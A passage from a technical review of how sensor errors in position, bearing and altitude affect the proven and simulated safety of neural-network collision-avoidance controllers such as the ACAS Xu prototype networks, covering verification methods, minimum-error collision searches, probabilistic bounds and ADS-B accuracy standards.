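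For a simple controller, Lin and colleagues can compute the minimum exactly. For a neural network, they first use a verification tool to bound the network's possible outputs across all allowed errors, then take the worst output within those bounds. The bounds can include outputs that the network never produces, so this method may classify a safe state as unsafe.

In Lin and colleagues' first test, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m or more from the centreline within 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images and chose bounds containing a given share of them. They proved the starting state safe for bounds containing up to 99.68% of the errors. With bounds containing 99.7%, the original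 controller could fail, but other settings of the same steering formula remained safe. The guarantee doesn't apply to the rare images with errors outside the bounds.

The second test uses a rover that avoids obstacles while moving at 1 m/s. When its headlights are off, the bound on its position error grows by 0.1 m along each axis every second, and the bound on its heading error grows by 0.02 radians. Lin and colleagues compared their results with random simulations of a table-based controller, running 10,000 from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi method found, because random errors seldom form the sequence that leads to a collision.

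They also compared their method with NNV, one of the tools that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used on the prototype networks. For a rover with position errors of up to 0.5 m along each axis and heading errors of up to 0.1 radians, the region NNV classified as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs. The gap generally widened as the period got longer. Part of the gap arose because they ran NNV so that it replaced the reachable set with a box after every step. The comparison still suggests that some proofs with sensor error fail because of the verification method, not the controller.

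Two other recent approaches address imperfect sensing. *GUARDIAN* (2026) computes verified bounds on the state estimate while the system is running and adjusts the controller's command to keep it safe within those bounds. For ACAS Xu, this would mean adding a layer that could override an advisory, so a proof would apply to the networks and that layer together. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends proofs that hold for unlimited time to cover the effects of finite-precision arithmetic, including in sensing. Rounding errors are normally far smaller than a position error of hundreds of feet.

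Lin and colleagues didn't test ACAS Xu, but HorizontalCAS would be a reasonable candidate for their method. With fixed speeds, it has three continuous variables (two position coordinates and relative heading), the same number as the taxiing aircraft and the rover. It also has only five advisories, so the calculation could check each one the network might give in the region around the state x. The prototype networks would be much harder to check because both speeds can vary. A grid with 100 points per variable has one million points for three variables and ten billion for five, and tau and the previous advisory would multiply the number of cases further.

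The timing would also need to change, because Lin and colleagues model a controller that responds continuously to its latest estimate, whereas HorizontalCAS keeps each advisory for one second. A proof would have to track which advisory was in force and allow the error to change the advisory only at the next update.

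## How small an error can lead the networks into a collision?

The smallest error known to turn a safe encounter into a collision for the prototype networks is 385 ft in range combined with 2.3 degrees in both bearing and heading. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) report it in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*. They calculate how wrong the inputs must be before the aircraft collide, instead of fixing an error and attempting a proof. Their method returns a list of wrong inputs, one per second, that ends in a collision, whereas the 5% experiment on HorizontalCAS produced neither a proof nor a collision.

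### One second with a wrong input

If x is the true state and e the error, each second of the encounter follows the rule

x_{t+1} = h(x_t, π(x_t + e_t))

Here π is the controller, which receives the wrong state, and h moves both aircraft for one second from the true state.

Suppose the ownship flies at 800 ft/s towards an intruder that approaches on a parallel course at 500 ft/s. The intruder is 10,000 ft away and 2 degrees to the right of the nose. For simplicity, the controller in this example always makes a strong turn away from the side where the intruder appears. It turns left if the input is correct, but a bearing error of 4 degrees to the left makes the intruder appear 2 degrees left of the nose, so the controller turns right at 3 degrees per second.

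One second later, the true range is about 8,700 ft and the intruder is 0.8 degrees left of the nose, mainly because the nose has swung 3 degrees to the right. Starting the calculation from the measured position would wrongly put the intruder 5.4 degrees to the left.

The next second starts from the true angle of 0.8 degrees, with a new error. The first right turn required an error of just over 2 degrees, but the controller now turns right again even with exact input, because the intruder is now actually to the left of the nose.

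Krish and colleagues score an encounter by the largest error required in any one second. To combine feet and degrees, they express each error as a percentage of the full range of its variable, which is 60,760 ft for distance and 360 degrees for each angle. An error of 1% is 608 ft or 3.6 degrees. The score for one second is the largest of the three percentages, so a bound of 1% allows all three inputs to be wrong by 1% at once.

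### Searching back from a collision

The search starts from one collision state and works backward in time, because there are far fewer collision states than starting states. For each of the five advisories, the algorithm undoes one second of motion to find the state from which that advisory would have led to the collision. It then searches for the smallest input error that would make the network issue that advisory there.

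The verifier nnenum, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also used for their closed-loop proofs, takes a true state, an advisory and an error bound. It either proves that no error within the bound produces the advisory or returns an erroneous input that does. A larger bound allows every error that a smaller one does, so if one bound is large enough to produce the advisory, every larger bound is too. Binary search can therefore find the threshold. Each call halves the search interval, so ten calls are enough to narrow an interval of 0 to 10% to the 0.01% tolerance that Krish and colleagues used.

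Repeating this for each earlier state produces a tree, with the collision at its root and a required error on every branch. The algorithm expands the unexplored branch with the smallest required error and stops when it reaches a valid starting state. The paper defines this as a state where the networks issue "clear of conflict" twice in a row.

For example, suppose a strong left turn from state P can lead to the collision with an error of 0.2%, and a weak left turn from state Q can lead to it with an error of 0.5%. The algorithm tries P first. If every way of reaching P requires an error of at least 0.7%, it tries Q. If an error of 0.3% is enough to reach Q from a valid start, the search ends with a score of 0.5%, the larger of the two errors on that path.

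A proof by contradiction shows that this score is the minimum. Suppose another path to the same collision needed at most 0.4%. Every branch on it would need less than the 0.5% branch to Q, so the algorithm would have followed that path to its start, stopped, and returned it before expanding Q.

A search that stops early can still rule out small errors. If it has explored every branch that needs an error below 0.4% and found no valid start, no error that small can produce that collision. The main practical limit is the number of branches, which can grow fivefold with each second.

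### What the minimum covers

The theorem applies to one collision state at a time and holds up to the search tolerance, which is about 6 ft or 0.04 degrees. The smallest error over all collisions comes from sampling, so it has no such guarantee.

Krish and colleagues sampled collision states with different headings on a circle of radius 500 ft around the intruder. They also tried Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the thresholds found so far and uses it to choose the next state to test. It came close to the lowest known threshold after about 110 searches, compared with more than 200 for random sampling. But it didn't consistently find that threshold, 0.63%, and settled on 0.65% instead. The model assumes that thresholds vary smoothly between neighbouring collisions, but they change abruptly near the lowest one.

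Those jumps also make it plausible that a lower value lies between the sampled points. In its ACAS Xu results, the paper states that "no smaller amount of noise will lead the aircraft into collision". This is too strong, because sampling doesn't guarantee a global minimum, as the paper itself says when describing the method. The 0.63% result is best read as an upper bound on the true minimum at these speeds, since a collision with that error exists.

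The search starts from final states in which the aircraft are exactly 500 ft apart and works backward in whole seconds, so it also misses encounters in which the aircraft first come within 500 ft between two advisories. The threshold for those encounters could be different.

The early stopping rule, by contrast, is conservative. Two clear-of-conflict advisories can occur well inside the 60,760 ft range, so a path may start mid-encounter. Extending it back to the edge of the range would add seconds, each with its own required error, which could raise the score but never lower it.

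### How large is 0.63%?

The unrounded threshold is 0.6336%, or 385 ft in range, 2.28 degrees in bearing and almost the same in relative heading. The paper lists the angle errors as 0.0398 and 0.0397, which match the percentages if they are in radians. Krish and colleagues then repeated the analysis with no error in some inputs. The table converts their percentages into feet and degrees.

| Inputs that may be wrong | Range error | Bearing error | Heading error |
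|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 385 ft | 2.28° | 2.28° |
| Bearing and heading | none | 3.05° | 3.01° |
| Range and bearing | 787 ft | 4.64° | none |
| Bearing only | none | 4.96° | none |
| Range and heading | 1,301 ft | none | 7.71° |
| Heading only | none | none | 8.11° |
| Range only | over 6,076 ft | none | none |

The networks are most sensitive to errors in bearing. A bearing error of 4.96 degrees, or 1.38% of the full circle, can lead to a collision when all other inputs are exact, whereas range errors of up to 10% were not enough on their own. This is probably because a wrong bearing can make the intruder appear on the other side and reverse the ownship's turn, while a wrong range only changes how far away the intruder appears, which mostly affects when the ownship turns.

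The bearing-only figure may overstate how much error the networks can tolerate when the ownship tracks the intruder by transponder, because bearing errors then cause heading errors too. When both can be wrong, an error of about 3 degrees in each is enough to lead to a collision.

The ranking also depends on how the paper scales the errors. It divides each error by the full range of its variable, which treats 1 degree as equivalent to 169 ft, but a sensor's errors need not follow that ratio. For example, no row exactly describes a sensor that measures distance to within 50 ft but bearing only to within 5 degrees. The "bearing only" row comes closest, and even 4.96 degrees is within that sensor's error.

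The 0.63% bound and the 5% bound in Julian and Kochenderfer's experiment are similar in size when the intruder is 10,000 ft away, because the two percentages have different bases. The 5% is a share of the current distance to the intruder, so at 10,000 ft it allows an error of 500 ft along each axis. At the same distance, the 0.63% bound allows 385 ft in range and about 400 ft sideways, plus a heading error that the earlier experiment left out. At 50,000 ft, the 5% bound is much looser in range (2,500 ft against 385 ft) but only slightly looser sideways (2,500 ft against about 2,000 ft).

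### Fixed speeds

Both speeds are constant, and the networks receive them without error. The paper lists 800 for the ownship and 5,000 for the intruder, with no units. If these are in feet per second, the intruder's speed is probably a misprint, because the networks' range for it ends at 1,200 ft/s.

The result can't be extended to other speeds. Bak and Tran found collisions that need no error, including a tail chase, so the smallest error that can lead to a collision over the networks' whole operating range is zero. Krish and colleagues sampled no collision that began as a tail chase and needed an error below 1%, but they excluded starting states that would lead to a collision without any error. Their threshold therefore measures how much error it takes to cause a collision in an otherwise safe encounter.

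The aircraft's motion, like their speeds, must be predictable, because undoing one second of it requires each combination of state and advisory to lead to exactly one next state. The intruder therefore can't manoeuvre unpredictably, and the ownship's turns must be exact. Sheikhi and Bak propose tests in which strong turns vary between 2.8 and 3.2 degrees per second and each advisory takes effect up to 0.25 seconds late. Adding this variation to the sensor error could only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged, because exact turns and immediate responses would still be possible.

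The threshold also depends on the controller. In a separate test with a formation-flying aircraft, Krish and colleagues found error sequences that caused collisions when the controller chose among 16 fixed commands. When they gave the same wrong inputs to the original controller, which can choose any value in between, the aircraft came close to the collision distance, but no trial ended in a collision. Similarly, errors that cause collisions with the prototype networks would not necessarily cause them with the standardised ACAS Xu.

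### Worst-case, constant and random errors

Each second, the search selects the most harmful error within the bound. This is a reasonable model of an attacker who falsifies position data, but ordinary sensor errors behave differently. A misaligned antenna, for example, might cause a bias that stays constant throughout the encounter. Independent random noise takes a new value each second, regardless of the last one.

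As in the HorizontalCAS analysis, the allowed errors include every constant bias and every run of random noise that stays within the bound. If a particular collision needs a worst-case error of 0.8%, a bias or random noise that always stays below 0.8% can't cause it. But when a worst-case error of 0.63% can cause a collision, a constant bias of 0.63% might not, because the harmful sequence may need errors to the left in some seconds and to the right in others.

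Most of the ACAS Xu trajectories that the search found required some error in over 75% of their seconds, and none required it in only one second. The largest errors tended to occur near the collision. Krish and colleagues describe the readings as consistently noisy, meaning that most of them are wrong, but not necessarily in the same direction. The search minimises the size of the largest error rather than the number of errors, so 75% isn't the smallest share of wrong readings that could cause a collision. A sensor with occasional larger errors might cause one with fewer wrong readings.

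The need for repeated errors lowers the chance of a collision much more when the errors are random noise than when they come from a bias. If a collision requires 20 wrong readings, and an independent random error has a 50% chance of producing each one, the chance of getting all 20 is about one in a million. If the same leftward bias would produce all 20, and the bias is equally likely to be left or right, the chance is 50%. Independent noise is therefore a poor model for transponder bearing errors, which tend to persist.

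Random noise also has no upper limit if it follows a bell curve. Even if every collision required at least one error above a known threshold, that threshold would therefore only limit the probability of a collision. Over 60 seconds with three noisy inputs, the chance of at least one such error is about 39% if the threshold is three standard deviations, and about 1 in 10,000 if it is five. For a bearing threshold of 2.28 degrees to equal five standard deviations, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.46 degrees. The true chance of a collision should be far lower than either figure, since one large error would rarely be enough to cause one.

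Simulating random errors is a poor way to find the worst case. In the rover test by Lin and colleagues, random simulations missed many unsafe states even though their estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs. Stable estimates therefore don't show that the simulations have found every unsafe state. Even methods designed to find harmful errors can miss the smallest one. On cart pole, a standard problem in which a moving cart balances a pole, the search by Krish and colleagues found a failure at an error size of 1.6%, while three earlier attack methods first succeeded at 1.65%, 13.2% and 14.7%.

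A constant bias would be easier to analyse than a worst-case error, which can change every second. For a known bias b, the controller π(x + b) gives one advisory for each true state, so the methods for perfect sensors apply once the inputs are shifted by b. A complete proof would still have to cover every possible b. No published study appears to have done this for the prototype networks.

### Work since 2024

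No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recomputed the 0.63% threshold or extended it to other speeds. The ACAS Xu benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe still consists of open-loop properties, so faster tools in that competition don't directly produce new thresholds. They could speed up the search, though, because it can use any verifier that returns counterexamples.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) examine how likely an advisory is when the inputs vary at random. Both cover single runs of the prototype networks, not whole encounters.

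The Hamilton-Jacobi method of Lin and colleagues could replace sampling collisions, since it covers every state on a grid for a given error bound. Repeating it with different bounds would narrow down the smallest error that makes an otherwise safe starting state unsafe. If both speeds are fixed, as Krish and colleagues assume, only three of the prototype networks' inputs vary, which is few enough for such a grid.

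## What do probabilistic analysis and simulation show about sensor error?

In simulations, realistic sensor error seldom causes an NMAC, but it can change an advisory and so turn a separation of more than 1,000 ft into an NMAC. These results are estimates from a finite number of runs. Some methods guarantee a probability, but so far they either cover a single run of a prototype network or assume the controller receives the true state. No one appears to have published a guaranteed NMAC probability for the prototype networks under sensor error.

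### Probabilities instead of bounds

Aviation standards describe some sensor errors statistically. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) cites a requirement for TCAS II and ACAS Xa that 99.7% of altimeter errors stay within 135 ft at sea level and 285 ft at 40,000 ft. The requirement doesn't limit the other 0.3%, so a proof that assumes a maximum error of 285 ft doesn't cover every error the requirement allows. Assuming a larger maximum would cover more errors but make the proof harder to obtain.

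A bound also gives the same weight to every error inside it, however unlikely. The problem is worst for transponder bearings, where Stroeve's simulations use an error with a standard deviation of 12 to 18 degrees. A bound that contained 99.7% of those errors would extend at least 36 degrees to either side. The tracker smooths the measurements before the avoidance logic uses them, but the error in its output has no hard limit either.

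Probabilistic analysis weights sensor errors by their likelihood, so rare errors have little effect on the result. But it needs a much more detailed error model, which specifies how the errors are distributed and how they are related across variables and over time. If this model is wrong, the calculated probability will be wrong too. A low collision probability also doesn't protect against an attacker who falsifies position data, because the attacker can choose the rare sequence of errors that causes a collision.

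### The probability that one run violates a property

One way to compute such a probability extends the star sets that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used in their closed-loop proofs. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines a ProbStar as a star set whose coefficients, the α's, follow a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions). Its probability is

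Pr(X) = Pr(Cα ≤ d), where α ~ N(μ, Σ)

Here C and d contain the star set's linear inequalities, μ is the mean, and Σ describes the spread of the α's and the correlations between them.

A layer's weighted sums do not change the α's, so the ProbStar's probability stays the same. When a ReLU splits a ProbStar in two, the probabilities of the parts add up to the original. After the last layer, the verifier adds the probabilities of the parts that violate the property. Because there can be many parts, the tool drops the least likely ones and returns lower and upper bounds on the total instead of an exact value.

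*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, from April 2026, divides up the inputs instead. It searches for boxes in which every input satisfies the property, and others in which every input violates it. If the errors in different variables are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for each variable. The probability of satisfying the property then lies between

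L = total probability of the safe boxes

U = 1 − total probability of the unsafe boxes

To find large boxes, the method samples inputs and fits a regression tree, which splits the space near where the samples change from safe to unsafe. A verification tool called CROWN then checks every input in each box. The method splits any boxes that CROWN can't classify as safe or unsafe, starting with the most probable.

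The paper compares the two methods on property 2 for nine of the 45 prototype networks. The table gives bounds on the probability that each of three of these networks satisfies the property. The first digit of each label stands for the previous advisory and the second for tau.

| Network | Hull method | ProbStar |
|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 98.5–100% | 93.4–99.7% |
| 3-1 | 92.3–97.2% | 91.4–97.0% |
| 3-7 | 92.4–99.99% | 91.2–99.8% |

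Across the nine networks, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation differ by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points for the hull method and 4.6 to 12.0 for ProbStar. The hull method's lower bound is tighter on every network, but ProbStar's upper bound is always at least as tight as the hull method's. If both methods used the same input distribution, their bounds can be combined, which puts the probability of a violation for network 3-1 between about 3% and 7.7%.

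A violation is not necessarily dangerous. The paper says property 2 requires that clear of conflict is never the best advisory. The original property only requires that clear of conflict not have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. The bounds probably refer to the original version, because clear of conflict would often be the right advisory for such an intruder.

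The bounds are also hard to relate to any real sensor, because the description of the ACAS Xu test gives neither the mean nor the spread of the normally distributed inputs. The distribution could represent a small error around one true position or a wide range of encounters. For transponder tracking, it would also need to include the correlation between bearing and heading errors, and both methods can handle correlated inputs.

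Even with a realistic distribution, these results would be open-loop. Suppose the chance of a violation is 2% in each second of a 60-second encounter. The chance of at least one violation is about 70% if the errors are independent between seconds, but only 2% if a single constant error determines the outcome in every second. The probability of a collision depends on the whole sequence of advisories, so neither figure measures it.

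*StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, presents a tool that applies ProbStars to complete control systems as well as single networks. The tool could in principle bound the probability that two aircraft ever come within 500 ft of each other, but no such bound appears to exist for the prototype networks under sensor error.

### Closed-loop guarantees with uncertain motion

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian, Strong and colleagues, 2021) bounds the NMAC probability over a whole encounter. Its guarantees cover random aircraft motion but not sensor error.

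They divide the states into cells, as in the HorizontalCAS proof, and work backwards from NMACs. In the slides for her thesis defence, Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, gives the rule as

Pr(c, a) = Σ T(c′ | c, a) · max Pr(c′, a′)

Pr(c, a) is an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC from cell c under advisory a, and T is the probability of moving to cell c′ in the next step. The maximum is over every advisory a′ that the network gives somewhere in c′. The rule resembles the one that produces the ACAS X table, except that it picks the most dangerous advisory the network might give instead of the best one available.

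If the network advises a climb in one part of a cell and a descent in another, with NMAC probabilities of 1% and 20%, the rule uses 20% for the whole cell. This may greatly overstate the risk, so the method splits cells during the calculation to reduce the error.

The networks in this study issue climb and descent advisories and are only loosely inspired by ACAS X. The computed probabilities of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) were slightly higher for the network than for the table it imitates, but over-approximation may account for part of the difference.

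The true state determines the advisory throughout the calculation. Enlarging each cell before finding the possible advisories, as in the HorizontalCAS experiment, could account for bounded sensor error. The result would combine random motion with worst-case measurements. A fully probabilistic version would instead weight each advisory by the chance that a measurement leads to it. That is fairly simple if the errors are independent from one second to the next, but if a bias persists, the calculation also has to track it, which adds a state variable for each biased measurement.

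Katz's thesis includes a model of measurement error in which the distribution of the error depends on the true state. She and her colleagues introduced it in separate work on designing perception systems. Some perception errors do more harm than others, so they use a measure of that risk to train a safer system. That work doesn't extend the earlier guarantees to sensor error.

### What the original simulations can show

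Statistical evidence about sensor noise is older than any of these methods. Julian and colleagues included sensor noise when they tested the prototype networks in 10 million simulated encounters. The final networks led to about 1,451 near mid-air collisions (NMACs), or roughly 1 in 7,000 encounters, compared with 1,472 for the lookup table.

Chance alone can produce differences of about 75 in either direction between counts of that size. The totals therefore don't show that the networks are safer than the table, although the abstract describes the networks as an improvement in safety. A case-by-case comparison would be more precise if the table and the networks faced identical encounters, but the paper reports only totals.

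The HorizontalCAS proof failed because of repeated reversals. In the simulations, the probability of a reversal was 3.1% for the final networks and 2.7% for the table. The simulated noise therefore didn't make the prototype networks switch direction in most encounters, although worst-case errors might.

The study can't isolate the effect of the noise because it has no matching set of noise-free runs. The rate also depends on the choice of encounters. The final networks issued an alert in 65% of them, far more often than on ordinary flights, so the rate isn't a risk per flight.

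Rarer failures need much larger simulations. Katz and colleagues point out that estimating an NMAC probability of one in a billion takes billions of encounters. Even if 10 million independent simulated encounters produced no NMAC, the 95% upper limit on the probability would still be about 3 in 10 million. Importance sampling reduces the effort by simulating dangerous cases more often and then correcting for the bias. *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (Luo, Filieri and Zhou, 2020) tests a version of it on an ACAS Xu network with only five hidden neurons. The method estimated the probability of particular on-off patterns in the neurons more accurately than ordinary sampling did with the same number of samples, but it doesn't give a guaranteed bound.

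### Repeating the same encounter with different errors

Stroeve, at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, isolated the effect of sensor error by simulating the same encounters with and without it. The simulation is agent-based, with separate, interacting models of the sensors, avoidance systems, pilots and aircraft. Both aircraft carry either TCAS II or a development version of ACAS Xa, so all advisories are vertical.

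Stroeve generated four sets of 50,000 encounters at about 12,000 ft, all of which end in an NMAC if neither aircraft reacts. In one set, both aircraft fly straight paths. The others include horizontal turns, changes in vertical rate, or both.

Each sensor error can combine a constant bias, chosen at random at the start of the encounter, with jitter, which changes at every time step. The altimeter bias has a standard deviation of about 54 ft and the jitter about 5 ft. The altimeter jitter is correlated over time:

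jitter(t + 1) = 0.88 · jitter(t) + new random error

About half of any altimeter jitter therefore remains after five steps. The range error has a bias of 125 ft and jitter of 50 ft (again standard deviations), and the bearing error has only jitter. Range and bearing jitter are each drawn independently at every step, which is probably too optimistic for bearing, since transponder bearing errors tend to persist.

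The simulated measurements pass through the actual ACAS Xa algorithms, including the tracker and the weighted lookup that studies of the prototype networks leave out. Stroeve ran each encounter once without errors and 20 times with different random errors, so each set has a million runs with errors.

### How a small error splits the outcomes

In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve later followed individual encounters through these simulations. In one encounter, two level aircraft with TCAS II are 84 ft apart vertically. Without sensor error, the upper aircraft climbs and the lower one descends, and they pass 684 ft apart. In one run with errors, the same advisories come at slightly different times, and the aircraft pass 734 ft apart. In another run with errors, the upper aircraft descends and the lower one climbs, so their paths cross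 and they pass 516 ft apart.

Altimeter errors can cause the crossing by making the lower aircraft appear to be the higher one. The combined error of the two altimeters has a standard deviation of about 76 ft, so it would reverse the apparent order of aircraft 84 ft apart in roughly one run in seven.

Sensor error has a more serious effect in an ACAS Xa encounter where both aircraft are descending and only one pilot follows the advisories. Without sensor error, that pilot is advised to maintain the descent and, five seconds later, to reverse to a climb. The aircraft pass 1,376 ft apart. In one run with errors, the second advisory is to descend faster, and the encounter ends in an NMAC.

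Stroeve then looked at straight encounters in which at least one run with errors ended in an NMAC. The vertical separations formed two groups, one below 200 ft and the other around 1,000 ft for TCAS II or 1,300 ft for ACAS Xa. This selection guarantees some small separations but doesn't explain why so many runs of the same encounters ended with more than 1,000 ft. The errors affect which sequence of advisories is issued, and the aircraft's subsequent motion magnifies the difference.

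### Why adding the error afterwards gives the wrong answer

As a shortcut, validation studies usually simulate each encounter once without sensor error and then add a random altimeter error to the final vertical separation. The method dates from a 1992 safety study of TCAS II, and validation studies of ACAS Xa in 2018 and 2022 still used it.

If the simulated vertical separation is d and the combined altimeter error has standard deviation σ, the shortcut estimates the NMAC probability as

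P(NMAC) = Φ((100 − d)/σ) − Φ((−100 − d)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula applies when the horizontal separation is less than 500 ft. With σ = 76 ft, a simulated separation of 200 ft gives an NMAC probability of about 9%.

For the encounter with a separation of 1,376 ft, however, the formula gives practically zero, because the error would have to be nearly 17 standard deviations. The formula misses the NMAC because it assumes the advisories are the same as in the error-free run. Altimeter errors much smaller than 1,300 ft could cause an NMAC if they change a climb into a descent.

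Stroeve compared the shortcut with simulations in which the same altimeter bias affected the advisories. The table shows how much higher the estimated NMAC probability was in the simulations.

| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Vertical rate changes | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The 63% increase is the most striking result but the least certain. In encounters with horizontal turns, ACAS Xa failed to prevent an NMAC in about 1 of every 20,000 runs with sensor errors, or about 50 in a million. Chance alone could change a count of 50 by more than a quarter, and the 20 runs of each encounter are not independent. The increase amounts to about 2 NMACs per 100,000 runs, whereas TCAS II had about 200 per 100,000 in the same set. The 10% increase for encounters with both kinds of manoeuvre is based on many more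 NMACs.

Stroeve suggests that ACAS Xa's designers may have tuned it too closely to simulations that used the shortcut, which would make it less robust when errors affect the advisories. This is untested but plausible, and it supports Stroeve's recommendation that regulators use different models from those the designers used for tuning, because regulators who used the same simplification would miss the same weakness.

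### Comparing sensor error with other risks

Stroeve found that sensor errors raised the NMAC probability proportionally more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II, but ACAS Xa's probability remained lower. In encounters with changes in vertical rate, the errors raised the probability by about 120% for ACAS Xa and 70% for TCAS II, compared with runs without errors, and ACAS Xa's probability was still about 11% lower than TCAS II's. When the encounters also included turns, the increases were about 75% and 25%, and ACAS Xa's probability was about 13% lower.

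In encounters with only vertical rate changes, almost all of the increase came from altimeter bias. In both sets of encounters with turns, adding range and bearing errors to the altimeter bias slightly lowered ACAS Xa's NMAC probability. The added errors changed the type or timing of advisories, which caused some NMACs but prevented more. A worst-case analysis can't show this benefit, because allowing more errors can never improve the worst outcome.

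In Stroeve's models, variation in pilot response typically contributed most to the NMAC probability, usually followed by encounter geometry and then sensor error. The models include pilots who ignore 10% of first advisories and pilots who always respond but vary in how quickly and strongly they do so.

A late response can be worse than no response. In one ACAS Xa encounter without sensor error, the aircraft pass 659 ft apart if both pilots respond normally and 450 ft apart if one doesn't respond. If that pilot responds late instead, the aircraft have an NMAC, because the system reverses its advisory just as the pilot begins to follow the first one. An unmanned aircraft that follows advisories automatically would avoid most of this variation in pilot response, so sensor error could account for a larger share of its remaining risk.

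### ACAS Xu and livelock

All the percentages above apply to vertical advisories from ACAS Xa or TCAS II. For ACAS Xu, Stroeve illustrates individual horizontal encounters but does not estimate how often they occur or how likely an NMAC is. These examples use software based on the 2020 ACAS Xu standard, not the prototype networks.

The examples also involve a different function from the collision-avoidance advisories. ACAS Xu's "remain well clear" guidance helps a remote pilot stay farther from other traffic before a collision threat develops. In the simulations, the pilot follows this guidance and steers back towards the planned course whenever the guidance allows.

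In the first example, the ownship and an unequipped intruder both fly at 110 knots on paths that cross at 90 degrees, and the ownship responds to the guidance after 12 seconds. It makes three sequences of left and right turns before it passes 2.0 km in front of the intruder. These turns add 5.1 km to its flight. With a delay of one second, the turns are shallower and add 3.7 km.

If the paths cross at 45 degrees, the ownship never gets past the intruder. It turns away, steers back towards its course and has to turn away again, while the intruder continues alongside. Stroeve calls this a livelock, a term from computer science for processes that keep reacting to each other without making progress. The aircraft stay at least 1.4 km apart horizontally, about nine times the NMAC limit, but the ownship can't get back on course. A livelock can also occur when both aircraft carry ACAS Xu and follow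 its guidance.

Livelocks can occur without sensor error, as these examples show. When Stroeve added sensor errors and random response delays to the 45-degree encounter, some runs still ended in a livelock. In another run, the ownship turned right and passed 1.8 km behind the intruder. This was closer than the well-clear standard allows, but it added only 3.3 km to the flight.

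## How accurate are ADS-B, transponder interrogation and airborne radar?

ACAS Xu locates other aircraft with ADS-B, transponder replies and an air-to-air radar. All three measure distance fairly well, but their accuracy in direction differs greatly. At a range of 10,000 ft, ADS-B that just meets the US legal minimum places an intruder within about 300 ft of its true position 95% of the time. At the same range, a radar that just meets its standard usually has a sideways error of no more than about 440 ft. Transponder bearings can be off by 5 degrees, which is about 870 ft at that range. An error that large can lead to a collision when an aircraft follows the prototype networks.

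### What an ADS-B message contains

An aircraft with ADS-B broadcasts its satellite-derived position and velocity at least once per second in flight. The ownship therefore receives the intruder's speed and direction of travel and doesn't have to infer them from a series of positions. It calculates range and bearing by subtracting its own position from the intruder's, so an error in either position affects them. If the two errors are independent and equally large, the error in relative position is typically about 1.4 times as large as either.

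The message also contains the intruder's barometric altitude. This usually comes from the same altimeter as the altitude in the transponder's replies, so the two sources can agree closely and both be wrong.

Finally, the aircraft broadcasts codes that describe the quality of its data. US law sets minimum values for these codes in 14 CFR 91.227 (eCFR, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*). The table gives the limits in force in July 2026.

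| Code | What it describes | US limit |
|---|---|---|
| NACp (Navigation Accuracy Category for Position) | Accuracy of the reported position | Under 0.05 nautical miles (304 ft) |
| NACv (Navigation Accuracy Category for Velocity) | Accuracy of the reported velocity | Under 10 m/s (33 ft/s) |
| NIC (Navigation Integrity Category) | A containment radius around the reported position | Under 0.2 nautical miles (1,215 ft) |
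| SIL (Source Integrity Level) | Probability that the position error exceeds that radius | At most 1 in 10 million per flight hour or per sample |

An accuracy of 0.05 nautical miles corresponds to a NACp of 8. Satellite receivers are often more accurate, and codes 9, 10 and 11 stand for errors of less than 30, 10 and 3 metres. Because each aircraft broadcasts its own code, the ownship can distinguish a precise report from one that barely meets the legal minimum.

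These limits suit air traffic control better than collision avoidance. *ADS-B Surveillance Separation Error Sensitivity Analysis* (Jones, 2009), a report for the FAA, examined how accurate ADS-B must be to match ground radar when controllers keep aircraft 3 or 5 nautical miles apart. It found that a NACp of 7, or 0.1 nautical miles, was enough in most cases near airports, though some needed 8. An error of 304 ft is less than 2% of a 3-mile separation, but more than half of the 500 ft that defines an NMAC.

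### Why an accuracy code is not a worst case

NACp describes the radius of a circle that contains the true position 95% of the time. One report in 20 can therefore have a larger error and still be consistent with the code. Satellite errors tend to change slowly, so large ones are likely to occur in consecutive reports. A one-minute encounter might have no errors larger than the radius, or it might have them in most of its reports.

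If the errors follow the same bell curve in every horizontal direction, the chance of an error larger than r is

P(error > r) = 0.05^((r/R)²)

where R is the 95% radius. With R = 304 ft, the chance of an error over 500 ft is about 1 in 3,000. The chance of an error over 1,215 ft, the NIC limit, would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. Yet the SIL limit allows such errors with a probability of up to 1 in 10 million. The large errors that SIL has to cover therefore come mainly from faults, such as a satellite that transmits a bad signal, and extrapolating from everyday accuracy would badly underestimate them.

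A closed-loop proof needs a limit that the error never exceeds. The NIC radius is four times as large as the NACp radius and comes much closer to being such a limit, but it doesn't cover every failure. The same law sets a separate limit of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour on the chance that an onboard malfunction makes the aircraft transmit false or misleading information. That risk is one reason ACAS Xu validates ADS-B against another source.

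The codes can also be out of date. An aircraft has up to 10 seconds to broadcast a change in NACp and 12 seconds for a change in NIC. Two aircraft approaching each other at 1,300 ft/s get 13,000 ft closer in 10 seconds, so the conflict could be over before the ownship receives a code showing that the intruder's position has become unreliable.

### Errors in reported velocity

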